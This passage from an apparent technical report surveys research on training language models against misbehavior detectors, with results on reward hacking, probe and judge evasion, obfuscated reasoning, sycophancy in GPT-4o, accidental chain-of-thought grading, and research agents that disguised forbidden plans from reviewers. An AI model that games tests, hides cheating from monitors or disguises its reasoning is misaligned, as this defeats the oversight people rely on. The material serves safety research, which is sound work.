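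Some signals are easier to obtain. Mahmoud and colleagues let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy absorbs the rubric. Its correlation with the independent judges' scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them in every run. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the start of exploitation. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average over six runs, whereas simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six. An error of 100 steps can still matter a lot, since the science run without dropout lost about five points per 100 steps after its peak.

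Early stopping also fails if the signal shares the rubric's omissions. Under the stronger training judge, both the independent rubric scores and the cheaper signal peaked near the end of training, so neither gave a reason to stop early. But when the same three models judged without the rubric, they usually preferred the answers the policy had written before training.

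## Experiments that put a misbehavior detector into training

Developers can also train against a misbehavior detector by reducing the reward whenever the detector flags the policy's behavior. MacDermott's probability argument is a reason to avoid this practice.

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-4o could read a stronger model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalized a model during training each time such a monitor flagged it, the model could keep cheating while its reasoning stopped revealing it. This showed that evasion can happen, but not how often it happens or what developers can do about it.

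### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied these questions with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They built three tasks in which the model learns to cheat without any prompting to do so:

- In the programming task, a solution earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. The model can cheat by replacing the tests with its own.
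- In the medical task, patients suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that matches a physician's earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns half a point.
- In the biography task, the reward counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy, so the model can gain by inventing facts.

Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training problems. The model answered without a chain of thought, so the detectors could use only its answers and internal activity.

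One detector was a probe, a small classifier trained on data from other tasks that reads the numbers inside the network while it processes an answer. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of reward hacking but no hint about the loophole. Wong and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. On separate programming examples, the probe caught 51% of the cheating and flagged 9.6% of the other answers, while the judge caught 67% and flagged 3.5%.

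A run counted as reward hacking if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones. It also counted if the model's answers collapsed into useless text, because that happened when the model was avoiding the detector. The table shows how many runs on the programming task counted as reward hacking.

| Intervention | Runs that reward hack |
|---|---|
| No detector, hard problems | 10 of 10 |
| No detector, easy problems | 6 of 10 |
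| Penalty from the probe | Most |
| Penalty from the judge | Most |
| Correct labels, with cheating answers dropped from training | 4 of 10 |
| Penalty from a probe trained on cheating from the same three runs | 0 of 3 |

Even correct labels failed to prevent cheating in four runs. The labels counted an answer as cheating only if it replaced the tests and its solution was also wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but had correct solutions still earned their reward, so replacing the tests became more common. Dropping an answer from training also doesn't train the model to avoid it, whereas a penalty does.

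In the experiment in the last row, Wong and colleagues had an unusual advantage because they let the model cheat in three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on the results, and then repeated those runs with the probe in the reward. Few developers could do every large training run twice. The same probe also suppressed cheating on seven new seeds, but in those runs the model learned to lower the probe's readings.

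### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by flipping some of the correct labels at random, to separate a detector's accuracy from weaknesses a policy could exploit. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy misses one cheating answer in ten and wrongly flags one honest answer in ten. These errors don't depend on any feature of the answer, so the policy can't learn to produce answers that the detector gets wrong.

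At both 90% and 70% accuracy, these simulated detectors matched or beat the real ones, both in suppressing cheating and in how well the model could program afterwards. Better recall explains part of the advantage at 90%, since the real judge was right 86% of the time but caught only 67% of the cheating. It doesn't explain the result at 70%, because that simulated detector caught about as much cheating as the judge did before training and flagged far more honest answers.

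With these rewards, a real detector can easily stop deterring cheating. Successful cheating earns 3.5 points, and an alarm takes away 3. With the 90% detector, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With the real judge's initial error rates, cheating earns about 1.48 and honesty about 1.45. If training then lowers the judge's recall from 67% to 30%, cheating earns 2.6.

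A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training. GLM 5.1, a more capable model than Qwen3 235B, was right on 85.2% of the initial test examples, and Qwen3 235B was right on 85.7%. But the policy solved 19.4% of the programming problems after training against GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before they answered helped Qwen and hurt GLM. Lyu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and safety in judges of mathematics.

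Easier problems also reduced cheating. The model cheated in six of ten unmonitored runs when it could initially solve 49% of the training problems, and in all ten when it could initially solve 20%. Doubling the length of the easier runs made hardly any difference, so the cheating wasn't merely delayed. The reward calculation suggests why. For honesty to be rewarded as much as cheating, a detector with random errors has to be 90% accurate at a success rate of 20%, but only about 76% accurate at 49%. This fits Nanda's argument that a detector only has to be harder to evade than good behavior is to learn.

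### How much of the alarm to pass on

The policy still gains from cheating if the penalty is too small, while a very large penalty can make avoiding the detector more valuable to the policy than solving the task. Wong and colleagues measured this balance as the average size of the penalty divided by the size of the other rewards over the first 20 training steps. They varied this ratio by changing the penalty's weight, the detector's threshold, and the form in which the alarm entered training.

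Runs in which the penalty made up a larger share of the reward had less cheating, with a correlation of magnitude 0.65. With the probe, these runs also had more evasion, but that correlation was only 0.24. The judge's penalties varied too little for the same analysis. The trade-off is therefore plausible, but the evidence that larger penalties suppress cheating is stronger than the evidence that they teach evasion.

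The results were clearer at the extremes. When the penalty rose smoothly with the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Dropping flagged answers instead gives the model much less information about the detector. This prevented the model from changing its internal activity to lower the probe's score, but it could still cheat by exploiting errors the probe had from the start. Dropping answers flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

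Wong and colleagues separated these two kinds of evasion by running the same answers through the original network and the trained one. If the probe misses the cheating in both, the answers are evading it. If it detects the cheating in the original network's activity but not in the trained network's, the network has changed. In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors, and its internal activity changed only after cheating had become common.

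The reason for the internal change is disputed. A researcher who had run similar experiments tested models from this task and found a smaller shift even when the reward didn't include a probe. In the researcher's view, a model that trains on its own cheating stops representing cheating as deceptive, and the probe loses its signal as a side effect. If so, removing the probe from the reward wouldn't fully protect the probe, and developers would need to prevent the cheating itself.

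A detector can get worse during training even when the model behaves well, so the model's answers alone can't show whether the detector still works. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never began to cheat. The probe initially flagged about 60% of the model's honest answers, and training reduced these false alarms almost to zero. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a fixed set of cheating answers, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%.

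### A poor alarm can be a useful training filter

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They used easier problems and stronger judges, set the detectors to flag more answers, and dropped the answers the probes flagged instead of penalizing them.

In the medical task, the original probe caught 18% of the sycophantic answers, flagged 10% of the others, and didn't reduce sycophancy. The new threshold raised recall to 75% and the false-positive rate to 48%. Together with the other changes, it reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The improved judge worked about as well and didn't affect performance.

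A detector that flags nearly half of all harmless answers would be useless for alerting human reviewers, but in training a false alarm only removes an example, which the developer can replace. The best threshold therefore depends on how the detector is used, and one copied from a deployed monitor may work poorly in training. Wong and colleagues chose the new thresholds using examples of the behavior they wanted to prevent, which a developer facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have.

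The biography results were more mixed. The improved judge reduced the share of answers with mostly invented detail by 86.2 points, whereas the original judge had not reduced it at all. But only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies were accurate, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole. The improved probe reduced cheating by just 9 points. It had detected 68% of the cheating in tests before training, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training.

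*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier paper from the same project, reports that models trained with its best interventions performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. But the later paper concludes that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance. Both papers study small models and known loopholes, so we can't apply their rates to a large commercial training run.

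### A detector that has gone quiet

Suppose the refund shop's classifier flagged 90 lies a week before training and flags two afterward. The drop could mean that the agent has almost stopped lying, or that it still tells 100 lies a week and the classifier now catches only 2% of them.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, produced both outcomes with the same training setup. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with one visible test and the rest hidden. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. The model usually cheated by writing an answer that fit only the visible test, which it could settle on before doing much reasoning. Two of the detectors therefore estimated how early in its reasoning the model had committed to its final answer, and training penalized early commitment.

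| Detector in the reward | Seed | Median score after training | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment measured at five points | 0 | 0 | 15.6% |
| Same | 1 | 0 | 93.8% |
| Same | 2 | 0 | 88.3% |
| Commitment measured at one point | 0 | 0 | 93.0% |
| Same | 1 | 0 | 13.3% |
| Same | 2 | 0 | 9.4% |

The runs with each detector differed only in their random seed. The share of cheating answers ranged from under 10% to over 90%, but the median score was zero in every run. The average score was no better an indicator of cheating, and for the detector that measured at one point, it was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

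A third detector, a probe, failed because of a setup error. It had passed its tests before training, but the training software read it at a different position in the text, where its score was practically zero from the first recorded step. By the end of all three runs, more than 95% of answers involved cheating. A developer who expects training to reduce the score may not notice such an error.

The setup made zero scores easy to reach. The penalty compared each answer with others to the same problem, so the model gained by committing later than average and had no fixed standard to meet. Three seeds per detector are also too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. But the table does show that good and bad outcomes can produce the same detector reading, which is all Zhou and Tao needed to show. They could tell the runs apart because they ran the hidden tests. The refund shop could do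 the same by checking a sample of decisions against its order records.

### Whether a held-out monitor stays accurate

Hidden tests exist for programming problems, but for many kinds of misconduct the best available check is a second detector. Developers who rely on this second detector assume that it stays accurate while the policy learns to evade the one in the reward.

Wong and colleagues checked this for judges on three of their runs. The accuracy of the judge used in the reward fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges that were not used in training fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. The uncertainty is large (one interval runs from 14% to 51%), but all three clearly got worse. Although these three judges came from different companies, they shared much of the first judge's weakness.

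In preliminary experiments in July 2026, researchers tested more combinations by training Qwen3-8B on programming problems against either a language-model judge or a probe, while tracking other detectors kept out of the reward. They looked at two ways a detector can get worse. It may give cheating lower suspicion scores than before, in which case a lower threshold can still catch it. Or its scores for cheating and honest answers may overlap more, in which case no threshold works well.

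Training against a weak judge tended to make the probes worse at telling cheating from honesty, and training against a probe tended to do the same to the judges. But training against a strong judge usually made the other detectors slightly better. The policy rarely fooled the strong judge, so it learned little evasion that would also work on the other detectors.

In one training run against a weak judge, the probes and the weak judges lost all ability to distinguish cheating from honest answers. A strong judge also got worse. Given one cheating and one honest answer, it rated the cheating one more suspicious 99.6% of the time at first, but only 81.0% of the time later. It still rated cheating as suspicious, but it had begun to rate honest answers as suspicious too. The experiments covered one model and one kind of task, and many of the differences were within the margin of error, so the results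 are better evidence that held-out monitors can decay than of which pairs are safe.

Training more often lowered held-out detectors' suspicion scores for cheating than it made cheating harder to distinguish from other behavior. A developer may therefore be able to restore a held-out monitor's usefulness by setting a new threshold after training, if correctly labelled examples from the new policy are available. Checking the monitor during training would also help, because the detectors got worse gradually. However, a developer who stops or adjusts runs whenever the held-out monitor's results look bad is starting to select for policies that pass it.

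Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward is a common way to preserve it as a held-out source of evidence. But Zhou and Tao cite Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that training that judged only a model's outputs could still make its reasoning less revealing, and that the effect carried over to new tasks.

### When the penalty produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave reported in 2025 that training a language model on preferences informed by a lie detector can make it either honest or evasive. Taufeeque and colleagues mapped similar outcomes for probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). According to Zhou and Tao, the result depended jointly on the strength of the detector, the size of its penalty and the size of the KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. Training produced honest policies when both penalties were high enough.

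This makes sense if the original policy is mostly honest. A strong detector removes the advantage of ordinary lies, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from developing unusual ones that the detector misses. Honest answers are then the easiest way to earn the reward. Zhou and Tao ran all their experiments with a very weak KL penalty, in a range where Taufeeque and colleagues had also found that cheating and evasion were common. Zhou and Tao's failures are therefore weak evidence about training with a stronger penalty.

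*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict the outcome from the relationship between two rewards, one for a policy's final output and the other for its chain of thought.

Suppose the refund shop rewards correct decisions and also rewards reasoning that cites the right purchase date. These rewards are aligned, because looking up the date helps the agent decide correctly. A reward for reasoning in English would be orthogonal, because the language doesn't affect which decision is best. If the shop instead rewards the agent for denying refunds and penalizes any reasoning about misleading customers, the rewards conflict. The agent then earns the most reward by misleading customers without writing about it. Zhou and Tao report that conflicting rewards of this kind can preserve the unwanted behavior and stop the agent only from discussing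 it.

The distinction also helps explain the results for penalties on answers. On hard programming problems, the task reward favors cheating while the detector penalizes it. Easier problems reduce this conflict because an honest solution can earn the reward and avoid the penalty. The refund shop could also reduce the conflict by rewarding its agent for correct decisions rather than for money saved, which might help more than a better detector.

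### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse the damage by adding a training stage that makes a model's chain of thought more informative about what the model goes on to do. This stage uses no detector, so the policy has no particular detector to evade.

For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for the i-th pair compares how probable the output oᵢ is after its own reasoning with how probable it is on average after all of them:

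rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains of thought, and the refund agent's denial has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 10% after each of the other three. The average is 27.5%, so the bracket is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the denial were 80% likely after all four, the bracket would be zero, because reading the reasoning would reveal nothing about the decision.

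A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless-looking phrases stand for particular actions. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how much training can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. They also concentrate training on the least informative chains of thought, so the model can't raise its average by improving cases that were already clear.

They tested the method on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to cheat on programming problems while hiding it from a monitor of its reasoning.

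| | Before | After, with the limit | After, without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Answers that pass all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Monitor's recall on cheating | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Monitor's false-positive rate | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to roughly 17%. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cases. Without the limit, the model cheated even less, but it also solved fewer problems and the monitor raised many more false alarms.

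Anwar and colleagues ran another test, similar to the refund shop, on a customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to hide product defects and leave this out of its reasoning. Before the extra training, when a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After the training, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

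The method also worked on models that nobody had trained to hide anything. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from a partial chain of thought whether a model's response would be safe. So training on a chain of thought doesn't always make it less useful to monitors. But Anwar and colleagues created the hidden misconduct themselves, and they haven't shown that the improvement would last through further training against a monitor.

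### Training on several detectors at once

If one detector is too easy to evade, a developer could train against several that work in different ways. If three detectors each catch 67% of lies and make unrelated mistakes, only 3.6% of lies will get past all three. Using three detectors also produces more false alarms. If each flags 3.5% of honest answers, together they will flag about 10%, but the medical task suggests that training can tolerate this.

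Supporters of this approach argue that fooling many different detectors at once should be harder than behaving well, especially for a model that is already fairly well behaved. They also point out that keeping good signals out of training has risks, because a model may not behave well in high-stakes situations if its training never covers anything like them.

The calculation depends on the mistakes being unrelated, but Wong and colleagues' results suggest that different judges are less diverse than they look. Combining a judge with a probe may be better because they examine different things, though in the July experiments each could become less accurate when the policy was trained against the other. A developer can test for this by training against one detector at a time and measuring whether the others stay accurate. The combination is most promising if they do.

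Opponents object that putting every detector into the reward leaves no held-out monitor. Reserving some detectors avoids this, but the reserved ones should differ as much as possible from those used in training, which leaves a less diverse set of detectors for training.

The two sides also disagree about which faults justify training against a detector. Some supporters would use detectors to train out everyday problems such as careless work and reward hacking, but withhold a model caught scheming rather than train it further. Critics worry most about this everyday use, because corrections to the chain of thought that may each seem harmless could together remove the evidence that would reveal a scheming model.

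## AI feedback as a training target in deployed assistants

A rule against ever training on a value model would forbid methods used to train today's AI assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their assistants partly on a language model's judgment of their answers, and in ordinary use these assistants are mostly helpful and rarely harmful. Both companies have also described cases where a model learned unwanted behavior from a reward.

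### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Anthropic had a helpful assistant that would also answer harmful requests, such as how to break into a neighbor's wifi. The usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a preference model learns from tens of thousands of human comparisons and then supplies the reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human comparisons about harm with comparisons made by a language model. For harm, people wrote only some short principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples, but they still supplied all the comparisons about helpfulness.

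| Step | What happens | Role of the model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | The assistant answers a provocative request, then explains what is harmful about its own answer | Critic |
| Revision | The assistant rewrites the answer, and a new model learns to imitate the rewritten answers | Critic, whose results become training examples |
| AI comparisons | The new model writes two answers, and a language model picks the less harmful one | Judge |
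| Preference model | Another network learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score | Judge, condensed into a score |
| Reinforcement learning | The new model trains to write answers that score higher | Optimization target |

The assistant critiqued and revised its response to each of 182,831 requests four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The new model learns from fixed examples, as GALAD does in the text games, so the first two steps put little optimization pressure on the critic.

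Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without a critique.

In the comparison step, the language model receives one principle and two answers, A and B. One such principle is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The model's probabilities for A and B become the label. If A gets 70%, the preference model learns to score A above B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Bai and colleagues trained one preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

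Crowdworkers compared the models by chatting with two at once and picking the better answer at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels. The models trained on AI feedback also almost never evaded sensitive questions.

Part of this advantage comes from a change in instructions. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which favored evasions such as "I can't answer that." In the final tests, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The model trained on the older labels was therefore rewarded for evasiveness that the tests penalized. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. The experiment clearly shows that AI feedback is easy to redirect,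 since a developer can edit a principle instead of collecting new labels, but it is weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people do.

### Signs of overtraining

Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made the models worse, as the overoptimization curves would predict. Some answers became too harsh, while others included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to almost any provocative request. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no and then told the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

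Bai and colleagues made several changes that seemed to help. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and they used all 16 principles for the labels because this made the preference model's scores more robust. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was usually almost certain, so they limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. A label of 99% trains the preference model to score the two answers 4.6 points apart, and the limit reduces the largest gap to 0.41 points. This probably helped because a policy then gains much less by taking a good feature to extremes.

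They judged most of these fixes by reading the answers, which was possible because the faults were obvious. They could have missed a subtle factual error that the preference model scored highly.

### Giving the judge and the policy the same rules

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 to teach its reasoning models to reason about written safety rules. A copy of the model first gets the relevant rules in its prompt, reasons about them and answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model to imitate both the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge that sees the rules and the answer, but not the reasoning, scores the answer, and this score is part of the reward.

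Suppose the refund shop's rules say that the agent may deny a refund only if it quotes the clause that applies. The judge can look for the clause in each message, which is easier than deciding whether the message seems honest. The agent also has the rule, so obeying it may be the easiest way to score well. But if the judge doesn't have the order record, the agent can still score well by quoting a real clause that doesn't apply to the customer.

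Researchers disagree about the imitation stage because it trains the model's reasoning directly. Critics fear that it teaches a model what its reasoning should look like. One researcher with access to versions of OpenAI's o3 from before safety training found that their reasoning contained less of the strange, repetitive wording seen in the finished model, though this doesn't prove that deliberative alignment was the cause. Defenders reply that imitating fixed examples gives a model little chance to learn to hide its reasoning, and that the reasoning in these examples agrees with the answers.

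The companies describe their current methods only in outline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that ChatGPT's training combines many reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and is liked by users. In a February 2026 podcast, Amanda Askell of Anthropic suggested that the company still uses something like Constitutional AI, along with training on the text of the constitution and other methods it may publish later.

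### When a reward teaches the wrong lesson

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

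The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To score newly written answers, such a reward has to predict how users would react to them, so it functions as a value model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change in the weights of reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If user ratings make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor it.

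OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, though none of the tests a new model had to pass measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it shared the new reward's main weakness. Some expert testers did warn that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

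*OpenAI's Where the goblins came from (2026)* reports that the company's models had begun using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, its answers used the word about 78 times as often as other answers did.

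OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without these creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers that contained them. This resembles the biases that Wang and colleagues planted in their judge, but it was unintentional. Although the reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate when the personality was off. Later training examples then included model-written answers containing goblins, which strengthened the habit.

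OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words even more often than GPT-5.4, though it never had a Nerdy setting. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but a preference for evasive wording could spread in the same way. It would also be harder to notice, because users are more likely to complain about a stray goblin than about missing information.

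### Keeping the reasoning out of the judge's sight

Developers now try to combine training with monitoring by rewarding only a model's answers and having monitors read its written reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's 2025 recommendation against "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning of frontier models. The recommendation came from Baker and colleagues, who found that a model they penalized learned to hide its cheating.

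Suppose the refund agent sends the same misleading message in two training runs. In the first, it reasons that the customer probably won't check the purchase date, and in the second, its reasoning looks innocent. A judge that sees only the message gives both runs the same score, so training doesn't directly favor the innocent-looking reasoning. A judge that also read the reasoning would score the second run higher.

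Even so, reasoning can become less revealing when training judges only the answers, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found. The way training updates the model helps explain this. Let z be the reasoning and o the answer. Reinforcement learning makes both more likely when the reward R(o) is high, because the update contains the term

R(o) × [∇ log P(z) + ∇ log P(o | z)].

The reward depends only on the answer, but the update also changes how the model reasons, which is how it learns to reason usefully. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that training rewards in answers can also spread to the reasoning.

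### How often the rule has failed

Anthropic has broken this rule by mistake, exposing models' chain of thought (CoT) to the reward function during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews the company's disclosures. It cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the largest error, which affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error occurred in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks, and had also affected the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

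A separate fault had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid exposing it. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk assessment doesn't depend much on monitoring the reasoning, so these errors may not reflect the care Anthropic takes with more central safeguards.

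The 8% error should have been easy to find. Inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would have had a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of turning up at least one with exposed reasoning. For the fault that affected under 0.01% of samples, the chance would have been at most 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic test of whether the reward changes when only the reasoning in an episode is changed. It estimates that one person could have built a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks.

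Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the mistake of grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI then built a system to detect such grading, ran it on past training, and found that it had made this mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge had scored 1.5% of the episodes in at least part of the training. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account.

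OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning did not measurably change the judge's scores, and a general measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed about constant. OpenAI repeated the training for another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on this measure. Redwood Research mostly agrees and says this evidence removes about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had.

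The remaining concern is that an average can't reveal changes in rare statements. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower reward only in those. It could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the general measure stays the same. This would involve 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a mistake.) Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so this share would be 150 million tokens. Redwood puts the probability that the training suppressed statements of this kind at about 3%.

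Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful plan that the model needed to think through. But developers would lose an early sign that the model has bad aims. Later models trained on its outputs could also learn to leave such signs out of their reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks that the reasoning of Anthropic's models reveals much less than that of OpenAI's. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning clearly from answers and sometimes think in the answer itself, so training on answers also shapes the reasoning. He doesn't think the accidental exposure of reasoning is the main cause.

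The compromise works only while models do their important thinking in writing. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. This shift would weaken monitoring even if no judge ever saw the reasoning, just as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes urgent work to strengthen monitoring at every stage of training.

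### Automated researchers that optimize the tests

AI agents can now revise a training recipe until its safety scores improve, which makes the tests a target even if the scores are never part of a reward. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce measured failures such as sycophancy and political bias. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a similar idea on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking.

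For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose their next attempts. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

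closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 60% to 90% on a benchmark has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 100%, 100% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its geometric mean is 46%, while its ordinary average is 70%. If it makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its geometric mean is zero.

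The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. Choosing the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure favors lucky results and methods that suit the particular benchmarks, so these figures alone don't show that the models behave better. Chen and colleagues therefore kept several tests away from the agents:

- One benchmark for each failure stayed hidden. For power seeking, this was based on the MACHIAVELLI games. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.
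- Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds open-ended conversations with a model to provoke bad behavior, found improvement for almost every failure and conversation length.
- The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used.

The hidden benchmark wasn't fully independent of the later tests, since Chen and colleagues used it to choose which leading method to try on Petri and the larger models. Petri played no part in that choice, so it provides cleaner evidence. The variety of benchmarks also mattered, since the improvement didn't generalize when the agents optimized only one.

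The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on the seven failures for which 28 researchers proposed ideas. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents could try again many times. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

A monitor read the agents' code before each attempt and could veto methods that broke the rules, for example by using benchmark data. A second monitor later checked all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and a full review confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent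 could learn from each veto how to describe its next attempt so that it gets approved.

In a further study, Chen and colleagues made Petri the target. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, testing more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or made it more aware that it was being tested, which guards against two obvious ways to fool an auditor. But Petri was no longer held out, so its scores were weaker evidence than in the main experiments. They also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring the old failures back.

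## Safety classifiers in deployed assistants

Anthropic trains its assistants partly on a language model's judgments, but it also runs separate classifiers alongside the finished assistants. The classifiers can reject a prompt or cut off an answer without changing the assistant's weights. They operate on real traffic, including prompts from people who try to fool them.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

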